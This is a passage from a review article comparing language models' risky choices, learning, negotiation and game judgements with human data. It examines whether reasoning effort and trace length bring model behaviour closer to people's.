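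Olmo 3's developers released copies from several stages of training. The reasoning version already chose by expected value after the first stage, in which it learned from example answers, and later reinforcement learning made little further difference when the question stated the probabilities. The developers built the chat version on that first-stage reasoning model, yet it ended up in the other group, so earlier reasoning training is not enough to keep a model close to expected value. Writing a trace before the choice may also matter, but comparing these pairs can't separate its effect from that of reasoning training.

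Ge and colleagues also fitted the choices with prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people distort gains, losses and probabilities. The results depended heavily on which version they used. One implied that people were extremely averse to risk and distorted probabilities far more than the language models did. The other fitted about equally well, but it produced similar parameter values for people and most models and attributed the difference to how randomly people chose between losses. The raw choices are therefore safer evidence than the fitted parameters.

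The study used only three base pairs, so it covers a small part of human risk-taking. It also limited each output to 1,024 tokens and excluded answers without a valid choice. If the limit applied to reasoning traces, these exclusions may have removed some of the questions on which the models reasoned longest.

#### Turning reasoning on in small models

*Sparks of Rationality* tests more kinds of choice and includes models whose reasoning can be switched off, so the same weights can be tested with and without it. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) mainly studied the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, but also tested the 8-billion-parameter version and models from the Llama and Olmo families. They compared the results with earlier findings about people, not with a new human sample.

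The first tests checked whether the models' preferences followed basic rules of rational choice, such as that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Models with reasoning turned on broke these rules less often. Some prompts told the models to maximize their monetary gain, so the tests partly measured how well they follow instructions. But the models also tended toward expected value in later tasks without that instruction.

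In one of these tasks, the model chose between a sure amount, from $10 to $100, and a gamble whose expected value was within 15% of that amount. With reasoning on, Qwen3 4B switched sharply to the gamble once it had the higher expected value. Without reasoning, the models' choices often barely changed with expected value. Turning reasoning off can therefore make a model less rational without making it more human, because people usually do take a gamble more often as it improves.

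Reasoning also left the model with little loss aversion. In coin flips with wins and losses of $5 to $14, Qwen3's λ was close to 1. Low loss aversion seems to be common among language models. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) estimated λ at 0.88 to 1.59 for nine models, compared with human benchmarks of about 2.25 and 1.96.

Some of Qwen3's choices were neither humanlike nor rational. People usually demand more to sell an object than they would pay to buy it (the endowment effect). Qwen3 4B did the reverse, with an average selling price of $5.17 and an average buying price of $7.89 for items such as a mug or a notebook. Tak and colleagues suspected that the model interpreted selling as getting rid of something unwanted, so they described the item as a gift that someone else wanted to buy, but the selling price stayed below the buying price. Qwen3 4B also accepted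 less compensation for longer waits, although the larger Qwen3 8B did not.

### Frightened models

Tak and colleagues found that reasoning made the direction of emotional effects more like that seen in people, although a model that maximizes expected value by default might be expected to ignore emotion. They induced emotions either by prompting the model to pretend to be a person feeling fear, anger, sadness or another emotion, or by steering, which adds a pattern associated with the emotion to the model's internal activity while it writes.

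In people, fear tends to reduce risk-taking and anger tends to increase it. With reasoning on, both prompting and steering moved Qwen3's choices in these directions. But the fear prompt was far too strong, and the model almost never gambled, however good the odds. Steering had smaller and less reliable effects, but the model still gambled more when the gamble was better, which is closer to how a frightened person behaves.

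The reasoning traces help explain the difference. With a fear prompt, they describe how a frightened person would choose, and the model then answers that way. This is closer to answering as a described person than to making its own choice, and the model can use the same ability to calculate for either, so the result doesn't contradict its usual preference for expected value.

It can also exaggerate human behavior. In one example, the first option saved one life for certain, and the second had a 75% chance of saving three lives and a 25% chance of saving five. The second option is better whatever happens. In the fear condition, Qwen3 4B wrote a long reasoning trace that correctly calculated the second option's average as 3.5 lives, but it still chose the first option, giving as its reason that fear favors certainty.

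The match with people was also incomplete. Sadness tends to make people less averse to gambles with unknown odds, but the sadness prompt made Qwen3 slightly more averse, and only steering made it less so. Neither anger nor sadness reliably changed how much the model relied on stereotypes when judging whether someone had broken a rule, although both can affect people's judgements. Matching the direction of an emotional shift is a much weaker test than matching its size, and Tak and colleagues had no new human data for comparing sizes.

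### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

A model can look rational in each answer and still contradict itself across answers. People do this with gambles such as an 80% chance of $10 and a 25% chance of $32, which are both worth $8 on average. In studies from the early 1970s, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose the gamble with the more likely win but ask a higher price to sell the one with the larger prize. This is called a preference reversal, since the choice and the prices imply opposite preferences.

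A preregistered experiment with 25,920 calls tested for the same pattern in Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. These models are newer than most in the studies above. The researcher used 28 pairs of this kind and ran each model at its lowest and highest reasoning settings. In separate calls, the models chose between the gambles and named a selling price for each.

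Suppose a model chooses the likelier win in a share q of its answers, and v is the probability that it prices the likelier win higher. The inconsistency rate is then

I = q(1 − v) + (1 − q)v

The first term is the classic human reversal, and the second is the opposite reversal. If q is 0.80 and v is 0.35, the rate is 0.52 + 0.07 = 0.59.

| Result in the main prompt format | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
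|---|---|---|
| Chooses the likelier win, prices the larger one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chooses the larger win, prices the likelier one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |

All four models became more consistent at the highest reasoning setting, with the largest improvement for Claude and the smallest for GPT-5.5. But the remaining contradictions were about as human-like as before. The classic reversal made up about 80% of contradictions at the lowest setting and 83% at the highest.

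Some inconsistency is unavoidable when a model's answers vary between calls. The researcher therefore calculated the least disagreement that any pairing of the choices and prices could produce, which is the absolute difference between q and v. Averaged over all the pairs, this minimum fell from 34.2% to 27.1%. About 60% of the 17.7-point improvement disappears on this stricter measure, perhaps because part of it came from less random variation.

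The models rarely contradicted themselves when one gamble was plainly better than the other, so they could compare gambles in general. They did so mainly when one gamble had a higher probability of winning and the other had a larger payoff. One possible explanation, borrowed from research on people, is that choosing between gambles draws attention to the probabilities, while pricing them draws it to the amounts of money. The models may also have learned the pattern from descriptions of the original studies, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

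It also can't show how closely the models' rates match people's, because there was no new human sample. The highest setting changed the visible answers as well as the hidden reasoning. They grew from 47 to 452 tokens on average, which could itself affect consistency. But Gemini also became more consistent, and its answers did not get longer.

### Predicting other people's gambles

Moving toward expected value can bring a model's predictions of risky choices closer to people's actual choices if the model starts out too cautious. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Both models role-played survey respondents from four cities, based on each person's age, gender, education and income, and answered the same nine or ten lottery questions as that person.

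Song and colleagues summarized the choices with a risk-aversion parameter, r, from a standard formula for the usefulness of an amount of money x:

U(x) = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r)

An r of 0 means choosing by expected value, and higher values mean more caution.

| City | Respondents | People | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 64 | 0.420 | 1.387 | 0.641 |
| Hong Kong | 997 | 0.765 | 1.620 | 0.509 |
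| Dhaka | 101 | 0.310 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Nanjing | 145 | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.229 |

The Sydney figures imply large differences in behavior. One lottery in Sydney offered an even chance of 0.5 or 20 units of money, worth 10.25 on average. By the formula, someone with the human value of r would accept about 7.3 units for certain instead, while the simulated respondents would accept about 1.7 with GPT-4o and 5.6 with o1-mini.

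The reasoning model, o1-mini, was closer to people than GPT-4o was in all four cities, although the difference between the models was not significant in Dhaka. GPT-4o was more cautious than people in every city, so a less cautious model could come closer to them. In Hong Kong, o1-mini was less cautious than the real respondents. This would be expected if reasoning moved the model toward choosing by expected value instead of toward human answers, and the two directions happened to coincide in the other cities.

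Other explanations are possible, because the models differ in more than reasoning. Both were prompted to compare expected values carefully but to give only their choices, so GPT-4o answered without writing out any reasoning, while o1-mini could reason before answering. The language of the prompt also mattered. For Nanjing, switching from English to Chinese raised GPT-4o's estimate from 0.357 to 0.951, even further from the human value of 0.130, but raised o1-mini's only from 0.229 to 0.250.

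Reasoning also improved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's predictions about gambles on *SimBench*. Here too, the model had to predict other people's choices, so it could calculate expected values without having to choose the gamble with the highest one.

A better average value of r did not make the simulated population realistic. The simulated respondents' risk preferences formed a similar single-peaked distribution in every city, while the real distributions differed from city to city and sometimes nearly had two peaks. Song and colleagues ran each simulated choice three times and kept the majority answer, which would have removed some of the variation the models produced.

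## Tasks that unfold over many steps

Unlike a choice between two gambles, many activities that researchers want to simulate, such as bargaining over a regulation or shopping online, take a series of decisions. Each decision changes what a person knows or can do next, so people also deliberate as they gather information, update their beliefs and plan ahead. If reasoning moves models away from human behavior by replacing quick intuition with calculation, it should do so less in these tasks, and it might even bring them closer.

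### Gathering evidence and using it

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) used a game that separates collecting evidence from drawing a conclusion. Pressing any of four buttons shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the other three 50% of the time. The player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds, then has to name the button that favors red. Up to three buttons are unavailable in any round, and only the final answer earns or loses points.

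In a live competition, 46 people played 100 games each and named the right button about 61% of the time. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, and the best possible strategy 68%. That strategy is to press the available button most likely to be biased, given the results so far, and to name the most likely button at the end.

The researchers divided each player's shortfall into two parts:

Sampling loss = best possible success − success if the player had used their own evidence perfectly

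Inference loss = success if the player had used their own evidence perfectly − actual success

They ran eight models at low and high reasoning effort: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 mini and GLM-4.5. The table shows average losses in percentage points.

| | Sampling loss | Inference loss |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Models, low effort | 8.0 | 13.9 |
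| Models, high effort | 5.1 | 2.9 |

Before rounding, high effort reduced inference loss by 10.9 points and sampling loss by only 3.0. The models used their evidence much worse than people did at low effort but better than people at high effort, so some got no closer to people. For example, gpt-oss-120b went from about 3 points worse than people to about 3 points better. But GLM-4.5 ended up almost exactly level with people.

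Even at high reasoning effort, all eight models did worse than people in sampling, although the difference was not significant for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A lack of reasoning doesn't explain this, because at high effort gpt-oss-20b used roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens to choose each press, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 to choose its final answer.

One pair of reasoning traces suggests why the final answers improved more. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b noted that button C had come up red twice and named C. At high effort, with the same evidence, it listed all 15 results, worked out how often each button had come up red, and correctly named A.

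#### Memory, sampling and inference

Guiomar and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the choices, to find out what reasoning changed. One parameter, β, describes memory. At 0, all evidence counts equally. Above 0, the player gradually forgets older evidence, and below 0, early evidence counts too much. A second parameter, m, measures how strongly the player's current beliefs guide the next press. A third, κ, measures how closely the final answer follows those beliefs. For a player with perfect memory and no favorite button, the chance of naming button i is

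Pr(i) = pᵢ^κ / Σⱼ pⱼ^κ

where pᵢ is the probability, given the evidence, that button i is the biased one. The table compares the values for people with the medians for the eight models.

| Parameter | People | Models, low effort | Models, high effort | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (distance of β from 0) | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Sampling (m) | 1.74 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 3.76 |
| Inference (κ) | 1.71 | 0.69 | 1.81 | 10.51 |

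Reasoning brought κ very close to the human value. Suppose the evidence makes one button 60% likely and the others 20%, 10% and 10%. People would name the most likely button about 80% of the time, according to the formula. The typical model would name it 49% of the time at low effort and 82% at high effort.

With more reasoning, the models' memory rose past the human value. People gave evidence from ten rounds earlier less than half the weight of new evidence, while the models at high effort weighted old and new evidence almost equally. The sampling parameter hardly changed and stayed at about a third of the human value.

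The human values come from fitting all 46 people as if they were one player. Their individual success rates ranged from about 37% to 77%, so the κ of 1.71 may blend consistent and erratic players. A model can match that value without reproducing the differences between people.

### Judging a game before playing it

People also have to think ahead when they judge whether an unfamiliar game is fair. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, invented variants of tic-tac-toe with different boards and rules, for a set of 121 games. They asked 238 people how likely the first player was to win and how likely a draw was, assuming that both sides played reasonably. From these answers they calculated the game's expected payoff:

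Payoff = Pr(first player wins) − Pr(second player wins)

A payoff of 0 means the game is fair, and 1 means the first player always wins. The researchers then had several computer players simulate the games, and compared the resulting payoffs with people's estimates and, for the 78 games where it was available, with the outcome under perfect play. The table gives R², the share of the variation across games that each comparison explains.

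| Simulated player | R² with people's estimates | R² with perfect play |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Looks one move ahead | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Looks about five moves ahead | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Monte Carlo tree search (a much heavier search) | 0.60 | 0.89 |

The player that looks one move ahead matched people almost as well as one half of the participants matched the other half (0.82). Deeper search gives more accurate payoffs but matches people less well. Simulating about six games per person best reproduced how much people's estimates varied. People therefore seem to judge a new game by imagining a few quick, shallow playthroughs.

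#### Language models as judges

In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the same team asked language models these questions. Chat models such as GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 matched people's payoff estimates poorly when they answered directly, and somewhat better with chain-of-thought prompting. Reasoning models generally did better still. But GPT-5 matched people less well than the older o3 did, even though its estimates were closer to perfect play (R² of 0.82, against 0.71 for o3).

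A model's fit to people must weaken somewhat as it approaches perfect play. People's own estimates have an R² of only 0.62 with perfect play, so a model that played perfectly could not match people any better than that. Longer reasoning may not have caused the drop from o3 to GPT-5, because the two models differ in many other ways. When Collins and colleagues varied each model's reasoning effort, its closeness to perfect play changed, but its overall fit to people barely did.

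GPT-5's payoff estimates for some individual games changed a great deal:

| Game | Low effort | Medium | High | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 board, three in a row wins, first player can only win diagonally | −0.63 | −0.21 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 4×4 board, three in a row wins, first player cannot win diagonally | −0.26 | 0.69 | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| 10×10 board, first player needs ten in a row, second needs nine | −0.71 | −0.37 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
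| 3×3 board, three in a row loses | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.00 | −0.03 |

In the first two games, GPT-5 at high effort predicted a certain win for the first player, while people on average thought the games were about even. In the other two, high effort brought its estimates close to people's. The study lists the ten games on which GPT-5's estimates changed most. Going from low to high effort moved the estimate closer to the human average in four and further away in six, which may be why the overall fit stayed about the same.

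The wording of the question also matters, because it asked about reasonable play, not what a novice would guess. When the researchers asked about optimal play instead, o3's estimates came about as close to perfect play as GPT-5's, which barely improved. This suggests that o3 distinguishes reasonable play from perfect play and that GPT-5 mostly doesn't.

The researchers also compared the models' ratings of how fun each game would be with ratings from another 246 people. Reasoning models usually matched people better than models that answered directly, but newer models were not consistently better than older ones. Again, changing the effort level made little difference.

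A model that matches people's judgements may still reach them in a different way. According to o3's labels, DeepSeek-R1 played out moves in only 15% of its reasoning traces about payoffs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 44%. They made comparisons with familiar games much more often, in 77% and 83% of traces respectively.

### Negotiations that never reach a deal

In a negotiation, the other parties' moves matter too, and there may be no single right answer. In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, Andric (2026) distinguishes between using a model as a solver, to find the best move, and as a sampler, to reproduce the range of things people would plausibly do, including conceding late, accepting a mediocre deal or failing to agree. A perfect solver could be a bad sampler, because it might play the same strong move every time.

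Andric had five agents, all run by the same language model, bargain over a regulation for up to fifteen turns. One represented a public authority and the others represented interested parties, such as banks in a negotiation over trading limits. On each turn, one agent chose to support, oppose, concede, make a counteroffer or leave, and gave a short reason. If the agents hadn't agreed by the end, the authority imposed a decision. Andric used three scenarios and ran each combination of scenario, model and setting 15 times.

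| Setting | Models | Runs | Ended in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notes, reasoning off | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 | 180 | 1 |
| No notes, reasoning on | The same models except GPT-4.1 | 135 | 0 |
| Structured notes, reasoning off | All four | 180 | 141 |

Without structured notes, 314 of 315 runs ended in an imposed decision, and turning reasoning on didn't change that. It did change how some of the negotiations went. In the electricity shortage scenario, DeepSeek's agents softened their positions in 14 of 15 runs, and no two runs followed the same path. A researcher who checked only for varied behavior might have concluded that the simulation was working. GPT-5.2, by contrast, made a counteroffer on every turn of every run.

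Before every move, each agent rewrote structured notes with five fields: its own concessions, other parties' concessions, the current state, an assessment of its opponents and the open issues. Andric tested several alternatives, mostly on Gemini. A larger token limit, free-form private thinking, notes on other subjects and a ready-made summary of which parties had softened their positions all failed to produce agreements. It seems to matter that the agent itself keeps track of the bargaining, but the study doesn't establish why.

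#### What the missing human data would settle

Andric has no data from people negotiating under these rules, so he compares the results with published findings about other negotiations. In the United States, for example, agencies that formally negotiate a rule with affected parties reach full consensus about a third of the time. There is no known human setting in which every negotiation ends the same way, so a model that never reaches agreement in 135 runs is very probably a poor sampler of human behavior.

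But the comparison doesn't measure how far any of the settings is from human behavior. The parties lose nothing by leaving the decision to the authority, so people might often hold out too. If 30% of human groups reached agreement under these rules, the models without notes would be off by about 30 percentage points, and the models with notes, which agreed in 78% of runs, by 48. If 60% of human groups agreed, the errors would be about 60 and 18 points. The notes could therefore make the simulation more or less accurate. Andric doesn't present the notes as realistic, since nearly all of the agreements they produced were compromises.

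Simple scripted agents that conceded more as the deadline approached reached a deal in 14 of 15 runs, while those that never conceded reached none. This shows that the rules allow agreement, but it is not evidence of what people would do.

### Choosing what to learn

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) includes data from 175 people who played a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 trials, they chose one of six potions to attempt, picked two or four ingredients in order, and found out whether the recipe worked. They then took a surprise test on all six potions. People received no extra reward for learning more recipes, but many tried possible recipes in a systematic order and then practiced the ones they had found.

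Five models played the game 50 times each, and three of them also played it with chain-of-thought prompting. People got the recipe right on 40% of the learning trials. Chain-of-thought prompting raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 70% to 79%, GPT-5 from 87% to 99% and Qwen3 32B from 68% to 85%, moving all three further above people.

A model could score well without learning much. GPT-5 typically found one easy recipe and kept repeating it. With chain-of-thought prompting, it chose the same potion as on the previous trial 98% of the time (54% for people) and scored 32% on the surprise test (64% for people).

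The next table compares the full distributions of people's scores and the model's using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap. Each cell shows the change in the statistic from the standard prompt to chain-of-thought prompting.

| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
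| Accuracy while learning | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.83 → 1.00 | 0.59 → 0.81 |
| Accuracy on the surprise test | 0.75 → 0.85 | 0.71 → 0.53 | 0.75 → 0.54 |
| Repeating the previous goal | 0.13 → 0.57 | 0.83 → 1.00 | 0.86 → 0.33 |
| Variety of goals | 0.32 → 0.14 | 0.99 → 1.00 | 0.99 → 0.93 |
| Trying recipes in a systematic order | 0.49 → 0.81 | 0.83 → 0.94 | 0.67 → 0.79 |

Chain-of-thought prompting moved the models closer to people in only 5 of these 15 comparisons. Its effects on Gemini were mixed. Without the prompt, Gemini repeated its previous goal about as often as people did, but with the prompt it did so much less often. Molinaro and colleagues suggest this may be because it found the recipes sooner and had more time to rotate among them. The prompt did bring the overall variety of Gemini's goals closer to that of people's goals.

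The prompt also made each model's runs more alike. The standard deviation of learning accuracy fell from 16 to 9 percentage points for Gemini, from 27 to 2 for GPT-5 and from 38 to 11 for Qwen, compared with 22 for people. GPT-5 and Qwen showed variance compression, meaning that their runs varied less than people did, only with step-by-step reasoning.

### Does reasoning help most where people deliberate?

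The button game best supports this idea, since people had to combine up to 15 results and high effort greatly improved how the models combined them. But people evidently chose their presses carefully too, and high effort closed less than half of the gap between the models and people in those choices. The potion game is stronger evidence against the idea, because people planned and tested recipes, yet step-by-step reasoning moved all three models' learning accuracy further from theirs. Negotiators surely deliberate as well, but reasoning did not change the outcomes of the simulated negotiations.

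Whether more reasoning makes a model answer more like people may depend more on how close people are to the best solution than on whether they deliberate. In the button game, people lost only 5.8 points through imperfect inference, so a model that reasoned perfectly could outscore them by at most that much. In the potion game, people were only 40% accurate, which left far more room for a model to outperform them. Judging new games falls in between, because people plan, but only shallowly.

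These comparisons cover different tasks and models, and none of the studies measured how much people deliberated. A better test would compare different points in the same task. When Collins and colleagues had 302 people play some of the new games, looking one move ahead best explained people's early and middle moves, but deeper search explained their moves near the end about as well. If reasoning makes a model more like people when they are deliberating too, a larger reasoning budget should do more to bring its moves closer to theirs late in a game than at the start.

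## Reasoning length and human hesitation

Response times roughly measure how much people deliberate. People usually take longer to answer hard problems than easy ones, and reasoning models usually write longer traces for hard problems too. A model can therefore write its longest traces for the same questions that take people longest, even if its answers differ from theirs.

### Seconds and tokens

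In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) compared people's response times with the number of tokens in the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1 and several other open reasoning models. The published study covers seven kinds of problem: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, checking whether statements are consistent, working out relations such as who is taller than whom, intuitive judgements about everyday situations, and ARC puzzles. In an ARC puzzle, the solver works out how one colored grid turns into another and applies the same change to a new grid.

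The measure is a correlation across questions:

Match in effort = Corr(log reasoning tokens, log human response time)

The correlation between human response times and the length of a model's reasoning traces is high when the questions that slow people down also lengthen the traces. It doesn't depend on overall length, so doubling the length of every trace would not change it.

For DeepSeek-R1, the correlation averaged 0.57 within a kind of problem and reached 0.97 across the averages for the seven kinds. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic took the least effort and ARC puzzles the most, for both people and models. The 0.97 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on only seven points and it is easy to tell a sum from a grid puzzle. The correlation within a kind of problem is a harder test, and it varied widely, falling to 0.43 for syllogisms and 0.27 for relations.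 *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) found rank correlations of only 0.16 to 0.30 on the ARC puzzles for five reasoning models.

Trace length may match human response time partly because longer questions take people longer to read and give models more to write about. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, removed the effect of question length in a test with 120 people and 160 very short stories. In one story, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and by the end "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The task was to pick the better explanation, either that Alec's phone rang during a performance or that Alec jumped up in front of everyone. Trace length still correlated with response time for all seven reasoning models, at 0.23 to 0.55. Averaging 25 traces per story raised the correlation for gpt-oss-20b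 from 0.41 to about 0.55, so studies that use a single trace probably understate the match.

It is less clear that the match depends on training a model to reason. In Arthur's test, the chat model DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.20 with a step-by-step prompt and DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.33, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found average correlations of 0.64 for R1 and 0.56 for V3 on six of the original tasks, without adjusting for question length.

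Six smaller models trained to imitate R1's traces had a correlation of 0.34, well below the 0.53 of the corresponding chat models. Hu and colleagues suggest that these models lengthen all their answers by about the same factor, 2.44, however hard the problem is. But a uniform increase would leave the correlation unchanged, so something else must have weakened it.

Reasoning length doesn't track human response times on every task either. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), a study of how people and models process made-up words, found no general correspondence between reasoning tokens and response times, although o4-mini showed a positive one.

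### The match at different effort settings

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* tested in May 2026 whether a larger reasoning budget improves the match between model and human effort. The study used gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort settings, on all the original tasks except ARC. The correlation between model and human effort was positive and statistically significant in all 36 combinations of model, task and effort setting, ranging from 0.24 to 0.91. It averaged about 0.51 at every setting. The correlation across the six task averages was 0.89 at every setting.

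The study compared each pair of effort levels with a Bayes factor. This is the probability of the data if effort changes the match, divided by their probability if it doesn't, so a value of 1 favors neither possibility. The three values were 0.41, 0.42 and 0.43, so the data were about 2.4 times as likely if effort makes no difference as if it does. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should now be about 70% confident that effort makes no difference. By the usual convention, a Bayes factor must be below one third to count as moderate evidence of no effect.

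The study concludes that the match does not vary with reasoning effort. The nearly identical averages are stronger evidence for this than the Bayes factors, since each factor is based on only 12 pairs of correlations from two closely related models. Arthur's results on the short stories are consistent with this. The correlation for gpt-oss-20b was 0.34 at low effort and 0.30 at high effort, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

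However, the effort setting barely changed trace length, and by the study's own criterion, a stable match is uninformative in that case. Longer traces would change the match only if some grew proportionally more than others.

The study's explanation is that a model learns during training how to divide its effort among problems, and that the effort setting only limits the total. Critics of the original work had suggested that trace length reflects a learned habit of wordiness, because models write at length even about 2 + 2. That habit is unlikely to be the full explanation, since the models wrote more for the harder kind of sum in 47 of 48 arithmetic comparisons, for example when a sum had three numbers instead of two or required carrying a digit.

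### Longer traces where people disagree

Unlike most survey questions, those problems have right answers. For simulating a survey, it may matter more whether a model reasons longest where people disagree. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil et al., 2026) tested this with ProbCOPA, a set of 210 inferences that are more or less likely instead of right or wrong. For instance, given a drought in a region, how likely is it that the crops perished, or that the water became contaminated? After some practice questions, 25 to 30 people rated each inference on a slider from 0 to 100.

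Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, rated every inference 30 times on the same scale. Each model had to judge how likely the event was, not how people would rate it, so its 30 ratings of each inference sample the distribution of its own judgements.

As a baseline, 30 new participants rated 30 of the inferences. Their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.98 with those of the original group. On Wasserstein distance, which measures how far ratings would have to move along the scale for one group's to match another's, all the models were much further from the original group than the new participants were. The models came closest on inferences that people considered very likely or very unlikely. They rarely used the middle of the scale, and their ratings almost always varied less than people's. Gemini 3 Pro's ratings varied less on all 210 inferences.

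Pooling the ratings of all eight models reduced their distance from people's ratings, but not to the human baseline. Suppose, for example, that a third of people answer 30, a third 50 and a third 70, while one model always answers 30 and another always answers 70. Each model's answers have a Wasserstein distance of 20 points from people's, but the distance for their pooled answers is 6.7, even though neither model ever answers 50. Pooling can therefore add spread without making any single model's judgements more human.

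More reasoning did not help in the same way. On the 30 baseline inferences, no model's median rating differed significantly between low and high effort, and the distributions of ratings did not change meaningfully. A test of Claude Opus 4.6 showed again why it matters how many reasoning tokens a model actually produces. Its responses had no sign of a reasoning trace at low or medium effort, and only about 20% had one at high effort, so Kamath and colleagues left the model out of the main analysis.

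Although the ratings matched people's poorly, trace length gave some indication of where people disagreed. The table shows the rank correlation of trace length with the spread of people's ratings and with their response times.

| Model | With human disagreement | With human response time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
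| Qwen3 235B | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.14 | −0.02 |

Grok 4.1 Fast, the eighth model, does not expose its reasoning. Among people, disagreement and response time had a correlation of 0.31, so trace length can correlate with one more strongly than with the other. The weak link between trace length and response time may also reflect the task, because the questions had no right answer and people had to move a slider to respond.

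The traces may have been longer where people disagreed because some inferences have many plausible alternatives, which give the model more to write about and people more to disagree about. In 90 of the 100 traces that Kamath and colleagues read, the model considered alternative outcomes, such as someone with a flat bicycle tire taking it to a shop instead of pumping it up. But after considering these alternatives, the model gives a similar number each time, so its answers show little of the disagreement among people.

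A researcher might still use trace length to flag questions likely to divide people. It would be a rough guide, since the correlation is 0.50 even for Gemini, and it wouldn't show which answers people would choose.

### Similar effort, different answers

Suppose 90% of people answer yes to an easy question after 2 seconds, and 55% answer yes to a hard one after 20 seconds. A model writes 100 tokens for the first and 1,000 for the second, and always answers yes. Its reasoning length increases tenfold, as does people's response time, but its TVD from people's answers rises from 0.10 to 0.45.

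Something similar happened in the tasks from the cost-of-thinking study. Hu and colleagues give these accuracy figures for six of them:

| Task | Questions | People tested | Accuracy of people | Accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | 84 | 60 | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| Arithmetic in words | 84 | 60 | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Syllogisms | 32 | 24 | 84.6% | 100.0% |
| Consistency of statements | 20 | 84 | 83.9% | 100.0% |
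| Relations | 84 | 310 | 72.1% | 94.2% |
| Intuitive judgements | 144 | 58 | 81.6% | 88.9% |

A model that gets every syllogism right can't reproduce the 15% of human answers that are wrong, even if its trace lengths closely follow people's response times. In Wang's data on the ARC puzzles, QwQ-32B solved only 20 of 400 puzzles, while at least one person solved 341 or more of them. QwQ-32B still tended to write longer traces for the puzzles that took people longer.

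People and models share some errors. On Arthur's short stories, people were right 82.5% of the time when DeepSeek-R1 was right, but only 47.8% of the time when it was wrong. This suggests that the same stories were hard for both, although R1 was more accurate overall, at 89.4% against 78.8% for people.

The match in effort also weakens when Wang compares attempts at the same question. On the same ARC puzzle, people's successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failed ones, perhaps because some people gave up early, while the models' successful traces were about 21% shorter than their failed ones. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the model result compares different models, not repeated attempts by one model. The contrast was less clear for the problems about relations, where successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analyzed them separately.

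A correlation between trace length and human response time can't show how a larger reasoning budget would change the answers. Harder questions may lengthen both, so the correlation could be just as high even if halving every trace left the answers unchanged. To find out, researchers have to vary the budget on the same questions and measure the answers, as Kamath and colleagues did on a small scale.

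Wang proposes a larger experiment that would randomly assign repeated runs of a model to different token budgets and measure how often it answers correctly. Testing how well the model simulates people would instead require measuring how far its answers are from the distribution of human responses. On a task like the syllogisms, a larger budget could raise the model's accuracy while moving its answers further from people's.

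## Why reasoning can move answers away from people's

On tasks like the syllogisms, a model that reasons more accurately may match people less well. But reasoning has also moved some answers away from people's in shopping and opinion studies, where there is no correct answer, so greater accuracy can't be the only cause.

Researchers have suggested several reasons why reasoning may move a model's answers away from people's. Writing out its reasoning may commit the model to one answer. Training may reward a single best answer at the expense of the rest. The model may work out what people ought to do and assume that they do it. Or putting a judgement into words may make it worse, as sometimes happens in people. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they predict a worse match with human answers in different cases.

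### Traces that settle on one answer

Suppose a model answers the same yes-or-no question many times and writes a new trace each time. Let Y be the answer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let Z be the trace. The variance of the answers then has two parts:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|Z)] + Var(E[Y|Z])

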